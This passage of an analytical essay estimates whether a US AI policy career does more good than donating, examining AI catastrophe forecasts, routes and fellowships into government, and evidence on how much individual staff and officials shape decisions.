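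Petra Kosonen, who has worked through several ways of discounting small probabilities, argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023) that the practice does not defeat the case for protecting the distant future. In one of her examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator rounds their own chance down to zero, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth, although firing together would probably have stopped it.

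Voting is reasonable for a similar reason. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012) that a voter in the 2008 presidential election had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, rising to 1 in 10 million in a few states. If electing the better candidate would benefit 330 million people by $100 each, a vote for that candidate in one of those states has an expected value of $3,300 to the country.

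The entrant in the running example lowers the risk by 2.5 in a million. Buffon's rule would round that down to zero, while Monton's would not. But Buffon's rule would also reject much ordinary safety regulation, which lowers each person's risk by even less. Four hundred such entrants would together lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, which few people would dismiss. That total suggests the example's round numbers are generous, because it equals the minimum reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from a programme costing up to $400 billion. To achieve it, the 400 entrants would probably have to change how money on that scale is spent.

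Counting many people's efforts together doesn't reduce doubts that apply to all of them, such as whether AI is dangerous at all. The stranger's magic powers raise a doubt of that kind, because if they aren't real, a thousand payments will fail just as one would. If each of the four factors were ten times smaller, 400 entrants would together lower the risk by only 1 in 10 million, and someone who still favoured the career would be relying on the vast value of the future.

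The objection is therefore strongest against the last row of the table. Someone who doesn't want remote possibilities to decide the question can leave out the 325 million lives and still count the other 825. The objection applies with much more force to a career that looks better than donating only when the million-year future is counted.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Even people who agree on the cost of a catastrophe disagree about its probability by a factor of more than a hundred. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Jones notes that the median was either 5% or 10% depending on the exact wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people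 who answered an adapted version before a public event at Harvard. People worried about AI are presumably more likely to attend a talk about it.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the most recent forecasts from a standing panel. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The medians for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

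The panel's figures can't be compared directly with those in a chart published by Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which seem to contradict them, because the chart covers "catastrophic harm" rather than the death of a tenth of humanity. In the chart, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. These estimates come from a late-2025 study in which, according to MIT Sloan, experts gave anonymous assessments over three rounds. The panel's own threshold is still well short of extinction. If a disaster killed exactly 10% of Americans, 33 million people would die, so using its probability with a V of 330 million would overstate the loss tenfold.

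Estimates from well-known individuals vary more widely. Scribner reports estimates of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10–20% but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers' question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Because the models learned from what people have written, their answer is weak evidence of anything beyond what people have written.

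Experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried. They may be less worried because they haven't studied the arguments, or people who were already worried may be more likely to study them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier exercise in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk worked through the question together. The worried group, all specialists, predicted a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, predicted 0.12%.

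These differences affect the result through r. The running example assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, which is a hundredth of a 10% risk. If changing the decision always removes a hundredth of the existing risk, the example changes as follows, again assuming that donations save one life per $4,000.

| Source of the estimate | Risk | Expected American lives | Matching donation |
|---|---|---|---|
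| Sceptical forecasters | 0.12% | 10 | $40,000 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 413 | $1.65 million |
| AI models | 10% | 825 | $3.3 million |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 1,337 | $5.3 million |
| Worried specialists | 20% | 1,650 | $6.6 million |

If the sceptics' figure is right and we count only living Americans, almost anyone with a professional salary would do more good by donating. Similarly, under Jones's test, no spending is justified if the risk is 0.12% and his other starting assumptions hold. But when he let the risk range up to 10%, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 86.5% of runs.

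The proportional rule is least believable for extreme estimates of risk. At Yampolskiy's 99.99%, it would make the career about ten times as valuable as in the running example, but someone that sure of disaster presumably thinks policy will fail too. A person who puts the risk at 10% or 20% because they think governments could still prevent a catastrophe has a better reason to take the job than someone who thinks one is almost inevitable.

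## The chance of reaching a post with influence in time

Factor a is the chance that the person reaches a senior or well-placed post and is in it when the decision comes. The running example puts this at 10%, which could reflect a 20% chance of reaching such a post and a 50% chance of being in it at the right time. If the 10% covers only the chance of ever reaching the post, and the chance of being there at the right time is still 50%, a falls to 5% and the 825 expected lives fall to about 413.

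### The 6% and the 10%

Published estimates deal almost entirely with the first chance. The best-known estimate concerns the Senior Executive Service, the roughly 7,000 posts that form the top grade of the American civil service, just below political appointees. In its original case for US AI policy, 80,000 Hours used what it called a very simplistic model, in which only federal employees in Washington are promoted to the Senior Executive Service. The model implied that a new employee would spend, on average, 6% of their career at that grade.

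80,000 Hours does not show how it reached 6%, and its own headcounts imply a lower figure. If the workforce stays the same size, the average share of working time that people spend at a grade equals that grade's share of all jobs. Seven thousand posts among 370,000 Washington employees is 1.9%, or about 3% with political appointees included. The 6% looks two or three times too high, unless the model covered a narrower group, such as people who stay until they retire.

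An entrant's chance of ever reaching the top is higher than the average share of a career that entrants spend there, because nobody spends a whole career at the top. If those who get there stay for eight years out of forty, an average share of 6% would mean that 30% of entrants make it, and an average of 1.9% would mean that nearly 10% do. 80,000 Hours suggested only that its typical reader's chance was above 6%.

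The 10% appears elsewhere in the same article as an assumption. 80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior people in government to understand advanced AI, and reasoned that if a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, perhaps 200 people should start on that path. The headcounts happen to support that figure for reaching a senior role over a full civil service career, but not for reaching one that matters to AI. 80,000 Hours notes that very few of the roughly 4,000 political appointments involve AI, and the same must be true of the Senior Executive Service.

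The model also leaves out Congress, think tanks and people who enter government from outside at a high level. A 28-year-old committee aide can have more say over an AI bill than most senior executives, so seniority is too narrow a test of influence. The model also doesn't account for timing, so a promotion in 2045 counts as much as one in 2028.

Self-selection could raise or lower the figure. People who read career advice and plan ahead are probably more ambitious than the average federal employee, and many have degrees that help people advance in Washington. 80,000 Hours once estimated that graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools had between a 1 in 8 and a 1 in 12 chance of winning a seat in Congress if they tried, compared with about 1 in 40 for congressional staffers. But most people who try have some reason to think they can win. 80,000 Hours had no similar data on promotion inside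 government, only the common belief that graduates of these schools rise faster.

Senior officials have to know about much besides AI, and they usually spend years working on other issues before they reach senior posts. Someone who came to Washington because of AI may refuse that work, or may leave when an AI company offers several times the salary. People with the same interest also compete for the same few posts. If 200 people enter and only ten relevant posts fall vacant, their average chance of getting one is at most 5%.

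### Routes and how long they take

| Route | Time to a post with some influence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff | 2–3 years from an internship, for strong performers | Low starting pay; the job depends on elections |
| Law or policy degree, then an agency | 2–3 years of study, then several of promotion | Slow hiring and a long ladder |
| PhD, then an agency or think tank | 6 years or more of study, then the job search | Little benefit outside technical niches |
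| Think tank, then a political appointment | Set by the presidential calendar | The right party has to win |
| Placement fellowship | Under a year from the deadline to the first day | Few places |

Congress is the quickest of the ordinary routes. Most of its jobs require few formal credentials. Interns spend much of their first few months answering phones, but 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

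The agencies are slower. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting at the bottom of the executive branch, because climbing from there is so hard, and suggests getting a law degree or a master's first and entering at a higher grade. Applicants can wait months to hear back from an agency. A security clearance, which many of the relevant jobs require, can take from a few months to more than a year.

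Working at a think tank can be a faster way into government. A new president has thousands of posts to fill and takes many people from think tanks that share the administration's outlook. Junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague in. But this hiring depends on the electoral calendar, so an analyst whose party is out of power has to wait until January 2029 at the earliest, and longer if that party loses the 2028 election. White House appointments also favour people with strong credentials, though how much depends on the president. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term.

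Officials whom 80,000 Hours interviewed recommended finding someone who is rising fast, working closely with them and becoming indispensable. They thought this less formal method could bring influence sooner than almost any other route, provided the person picked the right mentor. Picking the right mentor takes a good deal of luck, and the officials had succeeded in their own careers, so they may overestimate how often the method works.

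### Placement fellowships

A placement fellowship trains people and pays for them to work in a government office, a legislature or a think tank. The host gets an expert at little or no cost, and the fellow avoids most of the usual hiring process. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity that began in 2022, runs the fellowship aimed most directly at AI. The institute also covers biotechnology.

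Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. Written answers were due by 30 August 2026, and applicants then face interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, successful candidates keep their jobs while they train part-time and remotely, learning how the federal government works and practising writing memos. In April and May they approach the offices they would like to join, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare. Most start work in the summer.

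An ordinary Horizon fellow stays for twelve months and may get a second term. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, stay for six months and can go only to think tanks. A new senior level is for people with at least twelve years' experience. The host directs the work and Horizon funds it, paying $130,000 for an ordinary fellow, plus $20,000 in stipends.

Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January, reports that more than 80 fellows have been placed full-time since 2022 and that another 35 are due to be placed in 2026, the largest cohort so far. Horizon says staff capacity is the main obstacle to further growth. It also reports that nearly all fellows find a host, but this covers only people already accepted to the fellowship. It doesn't show an applicant's odds, which depend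 on how many others apply.

Over 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to the 2027 call. Founders Pledge evaluated the programme for donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, when it had placed about 50 people, and found that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. It also interviewed several fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers.

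TechCongress is older and smaller than Horizon. Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, reports nearly 140 fellows since 2015, including 15 who started in January 2026. TechCongress reports that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, but fewer stay in Congress. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of 130 fellows, or 27%, became full-time congressional staff.

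The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs by far the largest programme. Since 1973 it has placed scientists of all kinds, few of whom work on AI, in yearlong government assignments. AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class and an alumni network of 4,645.

| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2022 | 2015 | 1973 |
| Cohort | 35 (2026) | 15 (2026) | 281 (2024–25) |
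| Hosts | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Congress | Federal government |
| Outcome it reports | Over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs | Over two-thirds still in the public sector | 76% continued to advocate for specific policy |

The figures in the last row can't be used to rank the three programmes, because each programme counts something different. AAAS counts people who kept advocating, which could include a professor who occasionally writes to a senator.

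None of these figures measures influence either. An alumna who still works in Washington five years later counts as a success whether she drafts export controls or answers letters about broadband. Of the five TechCongress fellows who became congressional staff in 2025, only two have portfolios that explicitly include AI. One of the two also covers export controls and data-centre permits for a senator. Another of the five handles defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade for a congressman.

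People who win fellowships might have ended up in government anyway. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, from Harvard's People Lab, compares fellows with similarly motivated finalists, using data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and the gap was still significant up to eight years after they had started. The comparison is imperfect because selectors may prefer the finalists who seem most likely to stay, but it is still much better evidence than a retention rate, which has no comparison group.

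Horizon's spending gives a rough estimate of the cost per placement. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of the charity's tax filings, shows expenses of $0.2 million in 2022, $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, or $9.7 million in all. Dividing by the 50 fellows in the Founders Pledge evaluation gives $194,000 per placement, and dividing by the 80 in the January advertisement gives $121,000. The second figure is probably too low, because some of the 80 started after 2024 and their costs are missing. Both figures include the cost of Horizon's events, careers website and other programmes. A year's pay for one fellow is now $150,000 before overheads, so a cost of $150,000 to $200,000 per placement seems about right.

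If Horizon raises the chance of a government job by the same 30 percentage points as the programmes in the Harvard study, it spends $500,000 to about $670,000 for each additional person in government a year later. That falls within Eric Neyman's guess of $500,000 to $1 million for an additional career in AI governance. This gives the guess some support, although a government job after one year may not lead to a career. Some critics object to the source of the fellowships' funding, but that concerns harm more than cost.

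Other programmes prepare people without giving them a post. *Senior Program Associate* also describes Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time, remote programme that offers grants of up to $100,000. Its first two cohorts had more than 60 participants. Its intended participants include mid-career professionals who need support through a transition of three to twelve months, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* gives fellows three months to work on a research project of their choice.

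### Policy windows

A government post is only useful here if something important comes up for decision. Often nothing does for years, and then a crisis opens a policy window, a short period in which a change that was blocked becomes possible. Within 12 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed an order to freeze the assets of terrorist organisations. About six weeks after the attacks, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. Horizon takes around ten months from its application deadline to its first placements. At that pace, someone who began looking for a job in surveillance law after the attacks would have arrived long after the vote.

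So it matters how long a person has been in post before the window opens, and whether they stay. Suppose windows for AI policy open at random, once every five years on average. Someone who leaves government after a one-year fellowship has an 18% chance of being there for at least one. The chance is 33% after two years and 80% after eight. Retention doesn't measure influence, but it matters because an alumnus who stays has more chances to be useful.

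The person also has to be in the right office. 80,000 Hours expected at least 20 senior offices to have a part in AI policy, and warns that it is hard to predict which of them will win disputes over who is in charge. A specialist at the Commerce Department has no part in the response to a crisis if the White House decides to handle it alone. One way to reduce this risk is to become someone other offices call for advice. When COVID-19 arrived, biosecurity specialists who had spent years on an unfashionable subject very quickly became trusted advisers. This worked for people who already had a reputation, which takes time to build.

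### If the important decisions come soon

Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If he is right, the decisions that could prevent a takeover have to be made before the end of 2029.

Suppose two people choose this career in December 2026. One takes a three-year law degree and then spends four years working up to a post with some authority, reaching it at the end of 2033. For decisions within three years, that person's a is zero. The other applies for fellowships. Horizon's last deadline was in August. If the next round keeps to the same timetable, this person will apply in August 2027, start in the summer of 2028 and finish a one-year placement in the summer of 2029, a few months before the three years end. TechCongress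 takes applications in June and places fellows in January, so it could place the same person in Congress by January 2028.

The slow route can still be the better choice for someone who is unsure about the timing. Suppose the law degree offers a 20% chance of an influential post, and the fellowship offers a 10% chance but gets the person there in time whether the important decisions come early or late. With the running example's other numbers, the fellowship is worth 825 expected lives. The law degree is worth 1,650 if the decisions are certain to come after 2033, 825 if there is a 50% chance that they come within three years, and 330 if that chance is 80%. This comparison overstates the fellowship's value in one respect, since it assumes that the fellow finds a permanent job afterwards and keeps it into the 2030s. It also assumes that a new fellow and an established lawyer are equally likely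 to change a decision, which is doubtful.

The weight to give a three-year deadline is a matter of judgement. Christiano knows the technology well, but many other experts expect the next few years to be less dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast of 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, even if progress is rapid. However, the question defined a catastrophe as the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and a takeover could happen without that many deaths. Important decisions could also come early without any catastrophe, since governments are already writing the first rules for the most advanced models.

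For people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours recommends fellowships, congressional jobs and short or part-time master's degrees over law degrees and doctorates. It still thinks that spending some time building skills and contacts is usually worthwhile, except for people who are confident that AI will probably be able to match humans at most work by 2027. It also thinks that newcomers to AI policy are more likely to underestimate than overestimate how soon they will become useful. It offers no data for this, and an organisation that encourages people to enter the field will hear more from those who got in quickly.

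A short deadline favours people who already have the experience. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a second programme for them, which Horizon advertised in July 2026. Horizon planned to place AI security specialists in executive branch offices as soon as possible, and preferred candidates who had held a security clearance. Established professionals would earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior ones at least $250,000. The chance *a* may be several times the running example's 10% for a cybersecurity expert with ten years in government, but it may be close to zero for a first-year student if Christiano is right.

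### Elections, cuts and job security

People can also lose influential posts for political reasons just before they would have been useful. Congressional staff nearly always choose a party and stay with it, and an appointee who serves one administration will find it harder to work for the other party.

In January 2027, for example, the majority in the House of Representatives passes from the Republicans to the Democrats, who will then chair the committees and decide which bills come to a vote. Republican committee aides who spent two years learning to write AI legislation will lose most of their control over it, and some will lose their jobs, because the minority gets a smaller staff. Bills that Congress has not passed by then lapse. If the House Science Committee's draft from June 2026 is among them, its supporters will have to start again under a new chair. The change is an opportunity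 for Democratic staff, and the new chairs will be hiring.

If someone can do little while their party is in the minority, and their party holds the majority half the time, they have at best about an even chance of being well placed when a decision comes. Advisers could in principle reduce this risk for the field by encouraging some people to join each party, but that doesn't reduce it for the individual, who still has to pick one.

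Career civil service jobs used to be the safer choice because civil servants stay when presidents change, but these jobs became less secure in 2025. The federal civilian workforce shrank by more than 200,000 people. The first mass dismissals, in February, hit probationary staff, most of them in their first year or two in a post, and so fell on the people who had most recently taken the advice to join. The administration also closed the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which 80,000 Hours had recommended as a way in for people with advanced degrees. In AAAS's *Mar-Apr 2025* (2025), a newsletter for former fellows, the director of its fellowships wrote that the changes were affecting current fellows, incoming fellows and alumni. The same year, AAAS took on the first pilot cohort of a fellowship that places scientists outside the federal government, in non-profits, think tanks and companies.

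Job protection has weakened too. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the civil service, issued a final rule that lets the president move career posts with influence over policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies can dismiss people in that category much more easily, without the usual right of appeal. The office expected the change to affect about 50,000 posts, around 2% of the workforce. These are the kind of post that someone worried about AI would want, and a civil servant who reaches one can no longer count on keeping it until the next chance to shape policy.

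## How much one person in a policy post can change

Someone who reaches an influential post in time still has to change a decision. In the running example, the chance that they do, *i*, is 5%. This chance can accumulate across several decisions. An aide who works on ten important decisions, with a 0.5% chance of changing each, has about a 5% chance of changing at least one.

### How staff and officials affect decisions

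A person in a policy post can change a law most directly by writing its text. Members of Congress seldom draft their own bills. According to *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025), staff research the policy, write the legislation and look for support from other offices, though lobbyists occasionally hand them a finished bill. Whoever drafts an AI bill chooses whether a company "must" or "may" report a dangerous test result, and members may not notice the difference. State legislators have passed measures without noticing what was in them. In 1971 the Texas House unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for his work on "population control", in a resolution a member had introduced as a prank (Zelizer, *Legislating while Learning*, 2018). In 2018 West Virginia's legislators meant to give teachers a smaller raise, but passed the wrong version of the bill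 and gave them the full one.

Staff also brief legislators. Zelizer tested the effect of briefings with field experiments in a state legislature, giving legislators briefings on some pending bills but not others. Briefings made legislators more likely to support a bill, and the Niskanen Center, which interviewed him, reports that the effect spread to their officemates. The effect was strongest on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. A good briefing on AI may win over a sympathetic but unsure member, but it is much less likely to convert an opponent.

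Aides can also influence policy by choosing which experts a member hears. Zelizer, reviewing earlier research, describes legislators as having far more information than they can use and little idea which of it to trust. An aide who picks the witnesses for a hearing, or decides which memos the member reads beforehand, can affect the outcome without offering any opinion. In the House, this power belongs mainly to committee staff, who run the hearings and the sessions at which members amend bills.

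Officials can also block harmful policies. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they were rarely responsible for something remarkably good, and had more often prevented a policy that would have done unintended harm. This is plausible, since a proposal usually needs several people's agreement and one well-argued objection may be enough to stop it. But it is nearly impossible to check, because a bad idea rejected in a meeting leaves little trace, and the person who objected can't know whether a colleague was about to do the same.

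Finally, someone has to carry out any law that passes. If a law requires an agency to test dangerous AI models, officials there still have to decide which models count as dangerous, how to test them and which results should worry them.

### Dividing the budget by the number of officials

80,000 Hours tried to estimate how much one person can change by dividing the federal government's discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level. The table shows its published results alongside those from the same calculation using the $1.2 trillion total stated in its text.

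| Group | People | Published budget per person | Using $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior executives and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The published figures don't match the stated total. Multiplying 4,000 appointees by $425 million gives $1.7 trillion, and the two rows above give the same result. Discretionary spending was about $1.7 trillion in 2023, when 80,000 Hours revised the article, so the total stated in the text is probably out of date.

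The double counting mentioned earlier is a more serious fault, since the method allocates the whole budget again in each row. 80,000 Hours guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones.

Even a correct figure would measure the money that passes through an office, and most of that goes to the same programmes each year whoever is in charge. An appointee who oversees $425 million and can redirect 1% of it influences about $4 million. The method also works badly for AI, where important decisions can cost very little. The government's centre for testing AI models runs on about $15 million a year, so by this measure the whole centre matters about a tenth as much as one average senior official. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that negotiating an agreement to avoid a race between AI developers would need hardly any spending.

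### What economists have measured

Better evidence comes from government jobs with a measurable output. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. Schools, hospitals and ministries buy their own supplies through procurement officers, who often work with several organisations, so the economists could compare what one hospital paid for the same kind of item under different officers, and what one officer paid for it at different hospitals.

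When an organisation switched from an officer in the worst quarter of procurement officers to one in the best quarter, the prices it paid fell by 18% on average. Best and colleagues estimate that raising the worst quarter to the 75th percentile would save 4.6% of annual procurement spending, or about $4 billion. In one case, an officer buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified a supplier for not stating the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid close to the maximum price.

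The study's best-known result is that officers and their organisations together account for 39% of the variation in prices. That figure is a ratio of standard deviations, which measure how widely prices spread. Most such studies compare variances, the squares of standard deviations, and by that measure the share is about 15%. Officers alone account for 21% by standard deviation and about 4% by variance. An effect can therefore be worthwhile even if it explains only a small part of the variation in results.

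Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, applied a similar method to 851 managers and 494 offices that processed pension and benefit claims in Italy from 2011 to 2017. Replacing an average manager with one who is one standard deviation better (better than about 84% of managers) raised an office's output per worker by 10%. These managers can hardly hire or fire anyone. Fenizia attributes the gain mainly to older employees retiring when a more productive manager took over, while the remaining staff kept up the work. Differences between managers explained 9% of the variance in productivity.

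Janke, Propper and Sadun found little evidence that the top directors of English public hospitals affected their hospitals' performance, even though differences in pay suggested that employers thought some directors were better than others. These hospitals have 4,500 employees on average. In a VoxEU summary, they point out that the studies showing that managers matter had looked at small organisations or simple tasks.

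An AI testing team is small, but its task is not simple, so it is unclear which of these results applies. The Russian and Italian findings make it likely that individuals affect how well an agency does its routine work, such as how many models it tests in a year or how quickly it closes a loophole in a rule. They are much weaker evidence about *i*, because a procurement officer makes hundreds of similar purchases and the price shows how well each one went. An official may advise on whether to license powerful AI systems only once, and if no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the advice was good.

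The Russian study also examined a government rule favouring domestic suppliers, under which a winning bidder offering foreign goods received only 85% of its bid. Under the worst quarter of officers, the rule cut prices by 12%, because it drew local firms into auctions that had attracted few bidders. Under the best quarter it cut prices by only 0.7%, and for some of the most effective officers prices rose. The same rule can help or hurt depending on who applies it, which supports 80,000 Hours' emphasis on implementation jobs. But good officials and good rules don't always reinforce each other, since this rule partly made up for bad officials and did little for the best ones.

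### Congressional staff

Kao and Ji estimated how much House members' personal staff contribute to legislation. Staff don't sign the bills they write, so the economists followed aides who moved between offices. If an office starts producing more bills when an aide arrives, and the aide's old office produces fewer, the aide probably caused some of the change. They used payroll records for about 15,000 staffers from 2016 to 2022, roughly 2,800 of whom had moved.

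Staff accounted for at least 40% of the gap in the number of bills between high-output and low-output offices. For bills that got out of committee or passed the House, the share was only 20–25%, probably because committee staff and party leaders take over at those stages. It was about 40% for bills that became law. The method probably understates the effect of staff by attributing the work of anyone who never changed offices to the office itself. It may also overstate the effect, because a staffer's contacts, including lobbyists with ideas for bills, can follow them from job to job.

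That 40% belongs to a whole team. An average office has 13 people, so an equal split would give each about 3%. Roughly a quarter of staff work on legislation, and if those three or so people deserve all the credit, each gets about 12%. Setting *i* to 3% would change the running example's 825 expected lives to 495, and setting it to 12% would change them to 1,980. But these percentages are shares of a difference in output, not chances of changing a decision, and an office that introduces twice as many bills may not have changed anything that matters for AI.

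Kao and Ji found that people contributed less to legislation after becoming chief of staff, the most senior job in the office. Someone who wants to affect the text of an AI bill may do better to stay in a job that involves writing it.

Staff experience seems to matter most in the offices of committee chairs and new members. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) compared the experience of House members' staff with the members' legislative effectiveness scores, which reflect how many bills a member introduces, how far the bills get and how important they are. For a committee chair, about seven and a half more years of combined experience among the chair's legislative aides was associated with a one-point rise, equal to the average member's score for a two-year Congress. For a new member, five more years was associated with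 a rise of about 11%, though the true figure could be anywhere from just above zero to 21%.

Staff experience had a small effect for the average member, and a result that strong would appear about one time in nine even if experience made no difference. Larger staffs didn't help. This is discouraging for a newcomer joining an ordinary member's office, especially because Crosson and colleagues measured experience as years in Congress, and an AI specialist on a first placement has none. However, the score leaves out amendments, including the kind that Joel Burke drafted for the defence bill.

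In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) found that members who had employed the same senior aide were more alike in effectiveness than their party, seniority and other characteristics would predict. When shared policy aides were counted too, the members also voted more alike. This could be because aides bring their methods and opinions with them, or because similar members hire similar people. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the second explanation in 1973 for why members' votes matched their staff's advice, but later conceded that staff influence might have grown. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who share staff do not consistently vote more alike.

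When members of Congress suddenly lose staff, it is easier to tell how much staff contribute to their effectiveness. In 1995 the House stopped a group of caucuses from using official resources, and the members who led them lost the staff who had worked there. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that these members became less effective than their colleagues, even after allowing for changes in their positions and in which party held the majority. This is fairly good evidence that staff as a group matter, but it doesn't show how much difference any one of them makes.

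### AI expertise in the House

One person might count for more on a subject that hardly anyone else covers. Irwin reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (October 2026) that no House member's personal staff appeared to include anyone working only on AI. The 435 members have about 13 personal staff each, or more than 5,000 in total. Every office has someone who deals with AI when it comes up, along with several other subjects. Most of the technical knowledge comes from committee staff, who write briefings that personal staff adapt to their member's priorities.

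Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to be the first to change this. He is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI from January 2027, in addition to the aide who already covers it. Moran has introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and has co-sponsored another that would make them keep the ability to shut their models down.

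The fellow will have an interested boss and few rivals in other personal offices, which should raise *i*. But Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills, so the fellow will have much less control over their text than a committee aide. Moran was also already one of the most active Republicans on AI safety when he created the post. If members hire AI specialists because they already care about AI, comparing offices with and without specialists will overstate the specialists' influence.

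The shortage has two possible explanations. Members may want AI expertise but be unable to find or afford it, in which case a newcomer could be very useful. Or they may not think AI deserves a whole salary when each of them can employ at most 18 full-time staff. In that case, an AI specialist in a typical office will spend much of the week on other work. Moran's decision to pay for a specialist is a little evidence for the first explanation, while the fact that several hundred members haven't paid for one is evidence for the second.

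### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. People who favour policy careers often cite this rule, because analysts who had argued for something like it were working in the White House when it came out.

In 2020 Saif Khan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a co-author argued that China could not build state-of-the-art chip factories without equipment from the United States and its allies, and that those countries should restrict its sale. By October 2022 Khan had joined the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Tarun Chhabra, another of the centre's analysts, had also joined and ran the council's technology work. Jason Matheny, the centre's founding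 director, had gone to the White House too, but left a few months before the rule appeared.

The claim that these people changed the rule is an inference. It fits the order of events, since the proposal came first, then the jobs, then a policy that resembled the proposal, but other explanations fit too. The first Trump administration had already blacklisted individual Chinese companies such as Huawei, as 80,000 Hours notes, so the government was moving in this direction before any of the three arrived. President Biden's advisers may also have hired them because they already wanted stricter controls. In that case, the analysts may have improved the rule's design or brought it forward by some months without being the reason it exists.

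Dated drafts showing what each official added or removed would help to settle the question, as would testimony from whoever made the decision. Such testimony exists for some staff. When Rohit Kumar, deputy chief of staff to the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell, left in 2013, McConnell spoke on the Senate floor about three major deals negotiated with Vice President Biden. "We couldn't have done any of them without Rohit," he said, in a speech that Montgomery and Nyhan quote. People are generous in farewell speeches, but McConnell was at the negotiations and had no obvious need to share the credit.

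Dividing the credit for the chip rule among individuals would be harder still. If the rule needed both Khan's technical knowledge and Chhabra's seniority, removing either person would have prevented it, but if either was enough, removing just one would have changed nothing. An estimate of *i* based on this case would also need to include the analysts who moved into government with equally good ideas and failed to get them adopted, and nobody has a list of those analysts.

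A later president could undo whatever the analysts achieved. In 2025 President Trump rolled back the broad controls and turned to promoting American AI development. The rollback does not settle whether the controls lowered catastrophic risk while they lasted.

### The view that leaders decide and staff carry out

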